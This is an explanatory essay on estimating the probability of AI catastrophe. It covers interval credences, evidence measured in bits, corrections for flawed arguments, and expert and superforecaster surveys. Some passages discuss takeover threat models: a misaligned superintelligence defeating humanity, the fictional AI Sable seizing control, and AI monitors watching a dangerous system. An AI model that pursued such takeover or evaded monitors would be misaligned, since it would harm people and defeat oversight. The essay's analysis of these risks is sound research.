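Some philosophers want a credence to show how much evidence there is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people cannot express some arguments' probabilities as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a modern alternative, in which a person has a set of credences, often summarised as an interval such as 5% to 40%.

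A standard example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single credence in blue can explain both choices, because it would have to be below 1/3 for the first and above 1/3 for the second. If the credence is an interval instead, both choices make sense as ways to avoid betting on the unknown proportion.

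Intervals are also useful when someone has estimated several steps separately but doesn't know how they depend on each other. If one step has a 60% chance and another has a 70% chance, the chance of both is 42% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 30% to 60% otherwise. For five steps at 50% each, the interval is 0 to 50%, which includes both answers, 3% and 30%, from the earlier example of worlds where alignment is hard or easy.

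A range of probabilities is sometimes precise enough for a decision. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* considers someone who would act differently only if P(doom) were below 10% or above 90%. If every plausible estimate is between those figures, further analysis wouldn't change what the person does.

The main objection to intervals is that a very wide one may never narrow. Someone who starts with the interval from 0 to 100% has to apply Bayes' rule to every prior in it. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 leaves the lowest priors close to zero. However strong the evidence is, each possible final credence comes from some prior, so the interval stays at 0 to 100%.

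Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that the problem is quite general, while Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) replies that many imprecise credences avoid it. For example, an interval from 1% to 99% becomes 91% to 99.999% after the same evidence. But anyone who starts with that interval has to justify the 1%, which is the kind of judgement that intervals were meant to avoid.

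New evidence can even widen an interval. Suppose a friend writes a claim that Anna knows nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails marks. Before the toss, Anna's credence in heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so her credence in heads becomes 0 to 100%. The same happens if the denial faces up.

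Intervals can also lead to poor decisions. Suppose one bet on a coin of unknown bias wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and a second bet wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But each bet's expected value could be anywhere from −$10 to $15, so some rules for choosing with intervals allow a person to refuse both.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) asks experts to report the strength of the evidence on each side. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn defines Belief as the strength of the evidence in favour, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against from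 1. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have a star.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there won't be (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). These add up to 1, and

Belief = *C*, Plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

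In one study, a group of people who were concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100. Lohn shows that this figure could describe two very different states of mind:

| *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and thinks extinction fairly unlikely. The expert in the second row has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker can find out which expert is closer to the truth by asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

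But the 25% in the second row depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the expert raised *C* from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would be 50%. The formula also treats the unknown evidence as if it would divide in the same proportion as the known evidence. Dividing the unknown evidence evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9%.

Combining several experts' assessments is even harder. Lohn considers two experts who assign 15% and 20% Belief to a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Both rules assume that the experts' assessments are independent, which is doubtful if they have read the same papers. Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange and varied results, and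 that they are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

### Manski's ranges

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski recommends reporting every conclusion that the data and credible assumptions allow. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, though they may make it more precise.

For example, if there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050, and doom by then is impossible without it, the probability of doom by 2050 is between 0 and 60%, even with no assumption about what happens once superintelligence exists. If we also assume that people would have at least a 50% chance of avoiding doom once it exists, the range is 0 to 30%. If we add the assumption that they would have at least a 10% chance of failing, the range is 6% to 30%. Readers who reject the last assumption can still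 accept the range of 0 to 30%.

Combining several wide ranges can sometimes produce a narrow one. Manski imagines three doctors whose records put the survival rate under a treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all their patients, it must be between 50% and 60%.

The usual objection is that ranges based on weak assumptions are too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to incomplete surveys, but he later dismissed it because the worst-case errors were so large. Manski answers that researchers who get a wide range should admit that they can't draw a stronger conclusion.

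People still have to act, and Manski favours the minimax regret rule. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available alternative, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a government thinks the result of continuing AI development could score anywhere from 0 to 100, and the result of pausing it anywhere from 30 to 60. Continuing could turn out up to 60 points worse than pausing, and pausing up to 70 points worse than continuing, so under this rule the government should continue. If it only wanted to make the worst case as good as possible, it should pause.

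If the worst result of continuing is extinction, which the government scores at −1,000, minimax regret favours pausing, however unlikely extinction is. The answer then depends on whether extinction counts as a credible outcome, which is hard to decide without judging how probable it is.

### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander criticises the argument that the future of AI is completely uncertain and everything will therefore be fine, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which all specific scenarios are unlikely, so existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future. Cowen thinks people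 should go ahead with AI.

Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was safe. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everyone, wouldn't make the chance of that 1%. The items wouldn't be equally likely or equally specific, and someone could lower the figure just by thinking of more of them.

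Cowen is probably right that every detailed scenario is unlikely, but we can infer little from this about the total probability of doom. He also has a point that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything keeps working. That is a reason to be cautious about a P(doom) that has risen only because someone spent more time imagining disasters.

Alexander leaves another of Cowen's arguments unanswered. Cowen thinks that the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so stopping AI wouldn't preserve it, and that AI might help with other existential risks. This argument compares the available options instead of assuming AI is safe because its effects are unknown. But it depends on predictions that a radical agnostic should also doubt, such as that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms.

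### "Nobody knows, so it is 50%"

Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and gives the made-up example "are bloxors greeblic?" He doesn't conclude that P(doom) is 50%, because people know relevant things about AI and past technologies. In 2023 he estimated it at 33%.

The 50% comes from the principle of indifference, the rule of equal probabilities that Belrose and Pope reject in the debate about scheming. Applied to doom, it gives a different answer for each of these lists:

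| Possibilities, all treated as equally likely | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Doom; survival | 1/2 |
| Extinction; permanent disempowerment; survival | 2/3 |
| Doom; survival with very powerful AI; survival without it | 1/3 |

Each list covers every outcome exactly once, and the evidence is the same in every row. Someone who applied the principle to all three lists would have three different credences in the same claim, which is incoherent.

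The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose someone knows only that AI will take between one and ten years to surpass people at everything. If they treat every length of time as equally likely, there is an 11% chance that it will take less than two years. But they could instead treat every average speed as equally likely, from a tenth of the distance per year to the whole distance in one year, which makes the chance 56%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls describe much the same thing.

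Assigning equal probabilities makes sense when there is evidence of symmetry. The six sides of a well-made die are alike in every way that affects how it lands, but nobody has a similar reason to treat doom and survival alike. The arguments in the open debates behind Irving's 50% may well justify a figure near that, but the fact that the debates are unresolved is not itself a reason to choose 50%.

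## What justifies being nearly certain

Someone who rejects 50% as a default still needs evidence to move to 99% or to 0.01%, and Bayes' rule shows how much.

### Evidence in bits

One bit of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so each bit doubles the odds. For a person who starts at even odds, one bit in favour of a claim raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, a second raises them to 80%, and a third to 89%. The number of bits in a piece of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

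| Credence in doom | Odds | Evidence needed, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 bits for doom |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 bits for doom |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3.2 bits against |
| 2.6% | 1 to 37 | 5.2 bits against |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 13.3 bits against |

By this measure, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6% is a more extreme claim than Soares's 90%, but that depends on the starting point. Someone who starts at about 1%, because 100 earlier technologies did no such harm, needs only 1.4 bits of evidence for doom to reach 2.6%, and almost 10 to reach 90%.

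Two small probabilities can look close even when moving from one to the other takes a lot of evidence. In *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant points out that it takes more evidence to go from 0.01% to 1% than from 10% to 90%. The first change multiplies the odds by 101 and the second by 81.

Bits add up only if the evidence is independent. Seven independent observations of one bit each would take someone from 50% to 99.2%, but hearing the same argument from seven people would not. Some evidence is also weaker than it feels. Harms attributes Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism to many years of looking for solutions to alignment and finding none. Suppose such a search would certainly fail if alignment were nearly impossible, and would fail half the time if it were merely hard. Its failure would then be one bit of evidence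 for "nearly impossible" over "merely hard".

### Cromwell's rule

A credence of 100% is odds of infinity to one. No finite number of bits of evidence can raise a credence from 50% to 100%, or lower it from 100%. A credence of 0 is just as immovable. If someone with a credence of 0 in doom saw something that could happen only in a doomed world, applying Bayes' rule would mean multiplying zero by infinity, which has no definite value.

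The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving a probability of 0 for logical contradictions and a probability of 1 for logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The rule forbids certainty but sets no limit on how close to it a person may come. A credence of one in a trillion obeys the rule, although it would take about 40 bits of evidence to bring it back to even odds.

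### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found a more useful limit. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

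According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Going that low from even odds takes about 133 bits of evidence. The collider may well be safe, but nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

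Mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

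An argument can fail in its general theory, in the theory's application to the case, or in its calculations. If someone is 95% sure of their theory of AI, 95% sure that they have applied it well given that it is right, and 99.9% sure of their arithmetic, they should be about 90% sure that the argument is sound. Most of the doubt about AI arguments concerns the theory and its application. For example, *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* (IABIED is short for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for still seeming to reason from an older picture of AI, with a sudden leap in ability and values that fit a neat mathematical function.

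The same correction applies to very high and very low credences. In this table, the fallback is the credence in doom a person would have after learning the argument was unsound.

| | Argument for 99% | Argument for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is sound | 90% | 90% |
| Fallback | 10% | 5% |
| Calculation | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 |
| Resulting credence in doom | 90% | 0.5% |

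The pessimist's odds drop from 99:1 to about 9:1. The optimist's figure becomes about fifty times as high. A moderate estimate hardly changes. With the same trust in the argument and a fallback of 10%, an estimate of 20% becomes 19%.

A more extreme argument would not help either person much. If the first argument implied a 100% chance of doom, the total would still be only 91%, and if the second implied a 0% chance, the total would still be 0.5%. The pessimist has to be about 99% sure that their argument is sound to end up at 99%, and the optimist has to be 99.8% sure to end up at 0.01%.

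How confident a pessimist should be also depends on the probability they would give doom if this argument failed. One who would still give it 90%, because of other evidence, ends up at 98%. Someone in the 2023 discussion gave doom 90% or more and reserved about 10% for errors in their overall view of AI. But doom could still happen if that view were wrong. If they would give it 30% in that case, they could go as high as 93%.

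A second argument can make an extreme credence reasonable. Suppose two independent arguments for 0.01% each have a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that both fail is only 1%, so the optimist's total would drop from 0.5% to 0.06%. However, arguments about AI often share assumptions, such as whether trained systems have stable goals at all, and if a shared assumption is wrong, both arguments fail.

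### *Dissolving AI Risk* and the two kinds of average

In 2022 Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, assuming someone builds AGI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists Bates among the winners.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for six conditional probabilities, adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

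Bates got 1.6% by having a computer choose one person's answer at random for each of the six questions, multiply the six answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. One low answer is enough to make a product small. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the sixth answer can't raise that because it can't exceed 100%.

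Bates then summarised the 5,000 results by taking the geometric mean of their odds (the *n*th root of the product of *n* odds) and converting it back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same results was about 9.6%.

Several readers correctly objected that a person's credence should be the arithmetic mean over the possibilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether alignment is easy, with a 0.1% chance of doom, or hard, with a 50% chance. Out of 2,000 possible futures, alignment is easy in 1,000, and one of those ends in doom. It is hard in the other 1,000, and 500 of those end in doom. In total, 501 of the 2,000 futures end in doom, or 25%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3%, or about 60 doomed futures.

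Ord and colleagues' formula is also an arithmetic mean, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound. A geometric mean with the same weights would reduce the optimist's 0.5% to 0.02%, removing nearly all of the allowance for error.

The geometric mean of the odds is also zero whenever one of the probabilities is zero. If there is a 1% chance that doom is impossible and a 99% chance that its probability is 90%, the credence should be 89%, but the geometric mean gives zero. Bates had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before converting them to odds, so someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool different people's forecasts, but Bates interprets the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in.

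Choosing each answer separately also lowers the result. Suppose one respondent answers 20% to all six questions and another answers 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average product is only 3.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters combine low answers with high ones. In the real survey, keeping each person's answers together would have raised the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to about 17%.

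Bates argues more convincingly that a single number can hide important differences. In the coin example, finding out how the coin landed would be very useful, because easy and hard worlds call for different precautions. Bates recommends that funders spend much more to find out which kind of world we are in. It may even be more likely than not that the risk is below 3%, but this is compatible with a credence in doom of 10% or 20%.

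### Easy calls

People are rightly almost certain of many things they cannot predict in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares call these predictions "easy calls". In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two of their examples. A lottery ticket you buy tomorrow will almost certainly lose, although you don't know which numbers will come up. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, although nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

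Their main analogy for AI is chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish unless they played at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

Chess ratings show how confidently we can predict that a strong engine will beat a club player. A 400-point difference means the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one, so an engine rated 3,500 should score about 100,000 times as much as a club player rated 1,500. At these odds, the club player's best chance of winning may be a fault in the computer.

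Anyone who makes this prediction knows a lot about the situation. Programmers built the engine to win at chess, so nobody has to guess its goal. People have watched engines play huge numbers of games under the same rules, and both sides start with equal forces. Engines can overcome some disadvantage. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* reports that the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. But a beginner could beat any engine that had only a king and a few pawns. The essay also describes a blocked position that people can easily see is a draw but Stockfish rates as winning for White.

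Easy calls sometimes fail. Quirk searched the book for that phrase and found the case of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up at about 10,000 metres in 1972. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope. One failure doesn't discredit the method, since predictions made with 99% confidence should fail about one time in a hundred. But the book's successes are only weak evidence for it, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose most of them already knowing the outcomes.

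### Whether superintelligence is an easy call

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on predicting both that a superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict and that its goals would lead to such a conflict or leave no room for people.

The first is fairly close to the chess case. Quirk accepts it, and a large enough gap in ability would make up for almost any disadvantage. But the first dangerous system might be only slightly more capable than people, and people would start out controlling the factories, power plants and computers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) adds that cheaper AI systems could monitor the dangerous one for signs of malice, and that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't be able to keep those agents on their side either.

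The chess analogy doesn't support the second prediction, because it takes the engine's goal for granted. Quirk is less persuaded that a superintelligence would turn against people or fail to serve its creators. Here, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from how narrow the range of good outcomes is. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they imagine someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. The prediction is almost certainly false, even though one could write hundreds of stories that end this way, because it is so specific and nothing is steering the world towards it. They think the same is true of the prediction that superintelligence will be good for humans, since current methods give people very little control over where AI steers.

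The whale prediction is easy to reject because nobody is trying to make it come true. If a rich government had a long-term programme to breed purple whales and keep their number at eight, the prediction would be much harder to judge. AI developers are trying to build systems that leave people alive and free, so the second prediction is easy to judge only if their efforts will almost certainly fail. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts part of the argument that most destinations are bad, but argues that it doesn't justify so much confidence. For example, developers might first build AI agents as trustworthy as the best people and have them solve the rest of the problem.

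In the 2023 discussion, one commenter compares humanity to the pilot of an airliner that has lost every control except the throttle. The pilot can't say how long the flight will last, but it will end, and most of the possible endings are bad. Another commenter asks how anyone knows that we are in an airliner rather than a ship, which would just bob on the water if nobody could steer it. The argument from ignorance works for the airliner because the pilot knows about gravity. The equivalent knowledge about AI would be a well-tested theory of what goals training produces, which nobody has.

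Kraus thinks the case for doom leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On the third, Kraus objects to the book's fictional takeover by an AI called Sable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic. The UK AI Security Institute already tests leading systems for dangerous behaviour. These tests make the details of the story less plausible, but they may not be good enough.

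According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. If this requires a bleak answer to all three questions, each answer needs an average probability of more than 99.8%, given the ones before. And if Yudkowsky would still put the probability of doom at 10% after finding a flaw in the argument, the chance of such a flaw has to be below 1 in 180. A chess player can justifiably be that certain of losing to Stockfish, but the public arguments about AI fall far short of justifying such certainty, because we don't know what goals future systems will have and there are no previous cases to learn from.

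Harms partly agrees. He is very pessimistic himself, but he thinks a non-expert who finishes this one book as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake. He also says the book argues for a claim about the world rather than for a particular level of confidence in it. That is a fair defence, since a claim can be true even if the published evidence supports only moderate confidence in it.

### Confident safety

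Near-certainty that humanity will survive has to meet the same standard. The record of past technologies is a reason for optimism, but 100 harmless technologies only lower the chance of doom to about 1%. Lowering it further to 0.01% takes another 6.6 bits of evidence. Rejecting the arguments for doom doesn't provide that evidence, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it.

According to Quirk, the book quotes Yann LeCun as saying that people can design AI to be "both superintelligent and submissive to humans". This is the opposite prediction about the same unsolved problem. To be nearly certain of survival on this basis, LeCun would need strong evidence that such designs will work and that everyone who builds a dangerous system will use one.

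Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about techno-optimists implied a P(doom) of no more than about 0.015%. Someone who would fall back to 5% if their reasoning were flawed can go that low only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 330. Physicists could get closer to this standard for the collider because they had separate evidence that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. We have no comparable evidence from nature about superintelligence.

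Extreme confidence is much easier to justify for short periods. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over ten years, the risk is about 0.003% a day. So even someone who takes the danger very seriously should be more than 99.99% sure that AI will not cause human extinction tomorrow.

### Why a moderate figure also needs evidence

People faced with two extreme camps may be tempted to choose a probability between them. In *IABIED book review core arguments and counterarguments*, the reviewer says they looked for a middle ground between the views of Yudkowsky and Soares and those of their critics, and is still not sure what to conclude.

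A moderate probability can still be badly calibrated. If someone gave 50% to each of a hundred predictions like the one about purple whales, probably none would come true, although good calibration would require about fifty. The person who started the 2023 discussion thought that anything from 10% to 90% was reasonable for AI doom, because the field has no agreed theory yet, but that more extreme figures went beyond what anyone understands. That is a sensible warning about long arguments, but it can't be a general rule, because the prediction about purple whales should get far less than 10% even though nobody has a theory of whale colours two centuries from now.

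Reaching 50% can also take a lot of evidence. Someone who starts at 1% needs 6.6 bits of evidence for doom to get there, the same amount needed to go from 50% to 99%. Nobody can be moderate about every version of the question, because someone who gives 50% to doom by 2030 and 50% to doom by 2100 must give 0% to doom happening in the seventy years between.

The reviewer suggests that it is better to spread the credence over different levels of difficulty, a method that comes from the AI researcher Chris Olah. For example, someone might give a 40% chance that alignment is easy, 40% that it is fairly hard, and 20% that it is extremely hard. If they put the chance of doom at 1%, 20% and 90% in those three cases, their overall credence in doom is 26.4%. If researchers then found a method that cut the risk in the fairly hard case from 20% to 2%, the overall credence would drop to 19.2%. The extremely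 hard case contributes 18 points by itself, so the total can't fall below 18% until someone makes progress on that case or finds evidence against it.

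## What experts and forecasters say and how accurate they have been

Most people haven't worked out how likely they think doom is at each possible level of alignment difficulty, so they rely on other people's estimates. Some come from AI experts, and others from forecasters with a good record of predicting elections, wars and prices. How much weight the estimates deserve depends on how accurate these people have been, and on whether being right about ordinary events makes someone more likely to be right about doom.

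### Calibration and scoring

Checking a forecaster's calibration means grouping the claims they gave about the same probability and counting how many came true. If someone gave 70% to each of 100 independent claims, about 70 should have come true. Luck alone will often move the count by four or five, so 66 or 75 would not be a sign of poor calibration. Even 100 claims are barely enough to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 60%.

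Prediction markets allow much larger checks. Traders buy and sell tickets that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects their collective estimate of its probability. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms, over periods from hours to years, and found that prices were highly calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) also reports a systematic bias in some very consequential areas. Politics may be one of them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices are often too close to 50%, so events priced at 70% happen more than 70% of the time.

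A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and be right about both rates. The Brier score separates the two. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the credence, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

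On a single question, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If someone believes a claim to degree 0.7 and reports *p*, their expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, they would do best to report 100%.

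The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. This rule also rewards honest reports, but it penalizes overconfidence far more. Someone who gave 99.9% to an event that didn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1. Their logarithmic score is −6.9, and would have been minus infinity had they said 100%.

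### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose two forecasters answer 59 independent questions about possible disasters. One gives every disaster a 5% chance, the other gives every disaster 1%, and none happens. If 5% was right for each disaster, the chance of seeing none was also about 5% (0.95^59). If 1% was right, it was about 55% (0.99^59). The likelihood ratio is about 11 to 1 in favor of the 1% figure, which is fairly strong evidence.

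Telling forecasters apart by their records is much harder when the probabilities they give are lower. Favoring a forecaster who says 0.1% over one who says 1% by the same 11 to 1 would take about 270 questions on which the event didn't happen, and separating 0.01% from 0.1% would take about 2,700. No forecaster has a record that long for events similar to human extinction.

An overall score hides such differences almost completely. Over the 59 questions, a forecaster who says 1% collects a total Brier penalty of 0.0059, and one who says 0.01% collects practically none. On a single question about an event that happens, saying 60% instead of 70% adds 0.07 to the penalty, about twelve times the 1% forecaster's total. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* estimates that it could take a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who never goes below 1%. That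 estimate is for the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, the figure is about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic scoring rule leads forecasters to give higher probabilities, because the penalty is unlimited if an event they called impossible happens. They conclude that a forecaster who has a wide range in mind should report the high end of it. That is roughly true, but it needn't distort the forecast. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, and it is also the credence that person ought to have.

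### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, is the most elaborate attempt so far to collect such forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

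The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. For extinction by 2030, the two groups' medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, which differ by a factor of 200, compared with a factor of about 8 for 2100.

The superforecasters disagreed with each other more than the groups disagreed with each other. Excluding answers of zero, their highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. "What superforecasters think" therefore refers loosely to the middle of a very wide range.

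Superforecasters and domain experts disagreed less about the risk of catastrophe in general. Longterm Wiki gives median probabilities of 9% among superforecasters and 20% among domain experts for a catastrophe of any kind that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. These medians differ by a factor of about two, compared with eight for extinction by AI.

Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers' finding that "few minds were changed", even among the most active. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from the two extremes to work on the disagreement. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters,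 gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a peaceful but permanent loss of control to machines would not have counted.

Those two figures differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. Moving either group to the other's position would take almost eight bits of evidence, and months of argument had evidently not provided that much.

### The survey of AI researchers

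Katja Grace has led several surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts since 2016. In 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people, about 15%, took part. The survey asked about bad outcomes in four ways. Three of the questions were about extinction, and each of those went to a different random group.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
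|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to match people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

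The 5% and the 14.4% in the third row are the median and mean of the same answers, though people often quote them as if they were rival findings. The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

The numbers in the second row are higher than those in the first, but they shouldn't be, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity. Nobody saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the pattern resembles the one Tversky and Kahneman found in their experiments on the conjunction fallacy, where a stated cause made an outcome easier to believe.

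Critics have said that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered anything reached the end. The best evidence against the criticism is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a special interest in the danger did not produce that number. But everyone in the sample had chosen to work on AI, and this comparison can't show how that choice affected their views.

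Grace also concedes that the wording combines extinction with disempowerment, and that some respondents wrote in that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so "5% chance of extinction" may overstate what they believe. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still forthcoming when it wrote the FAQ.

### The expert panel

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since the summer of 2025. The panel has about 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which panelists estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

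The figures are the experts' medians. Panelists gave one answer for a world in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The middle column, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), has no such condition.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
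|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
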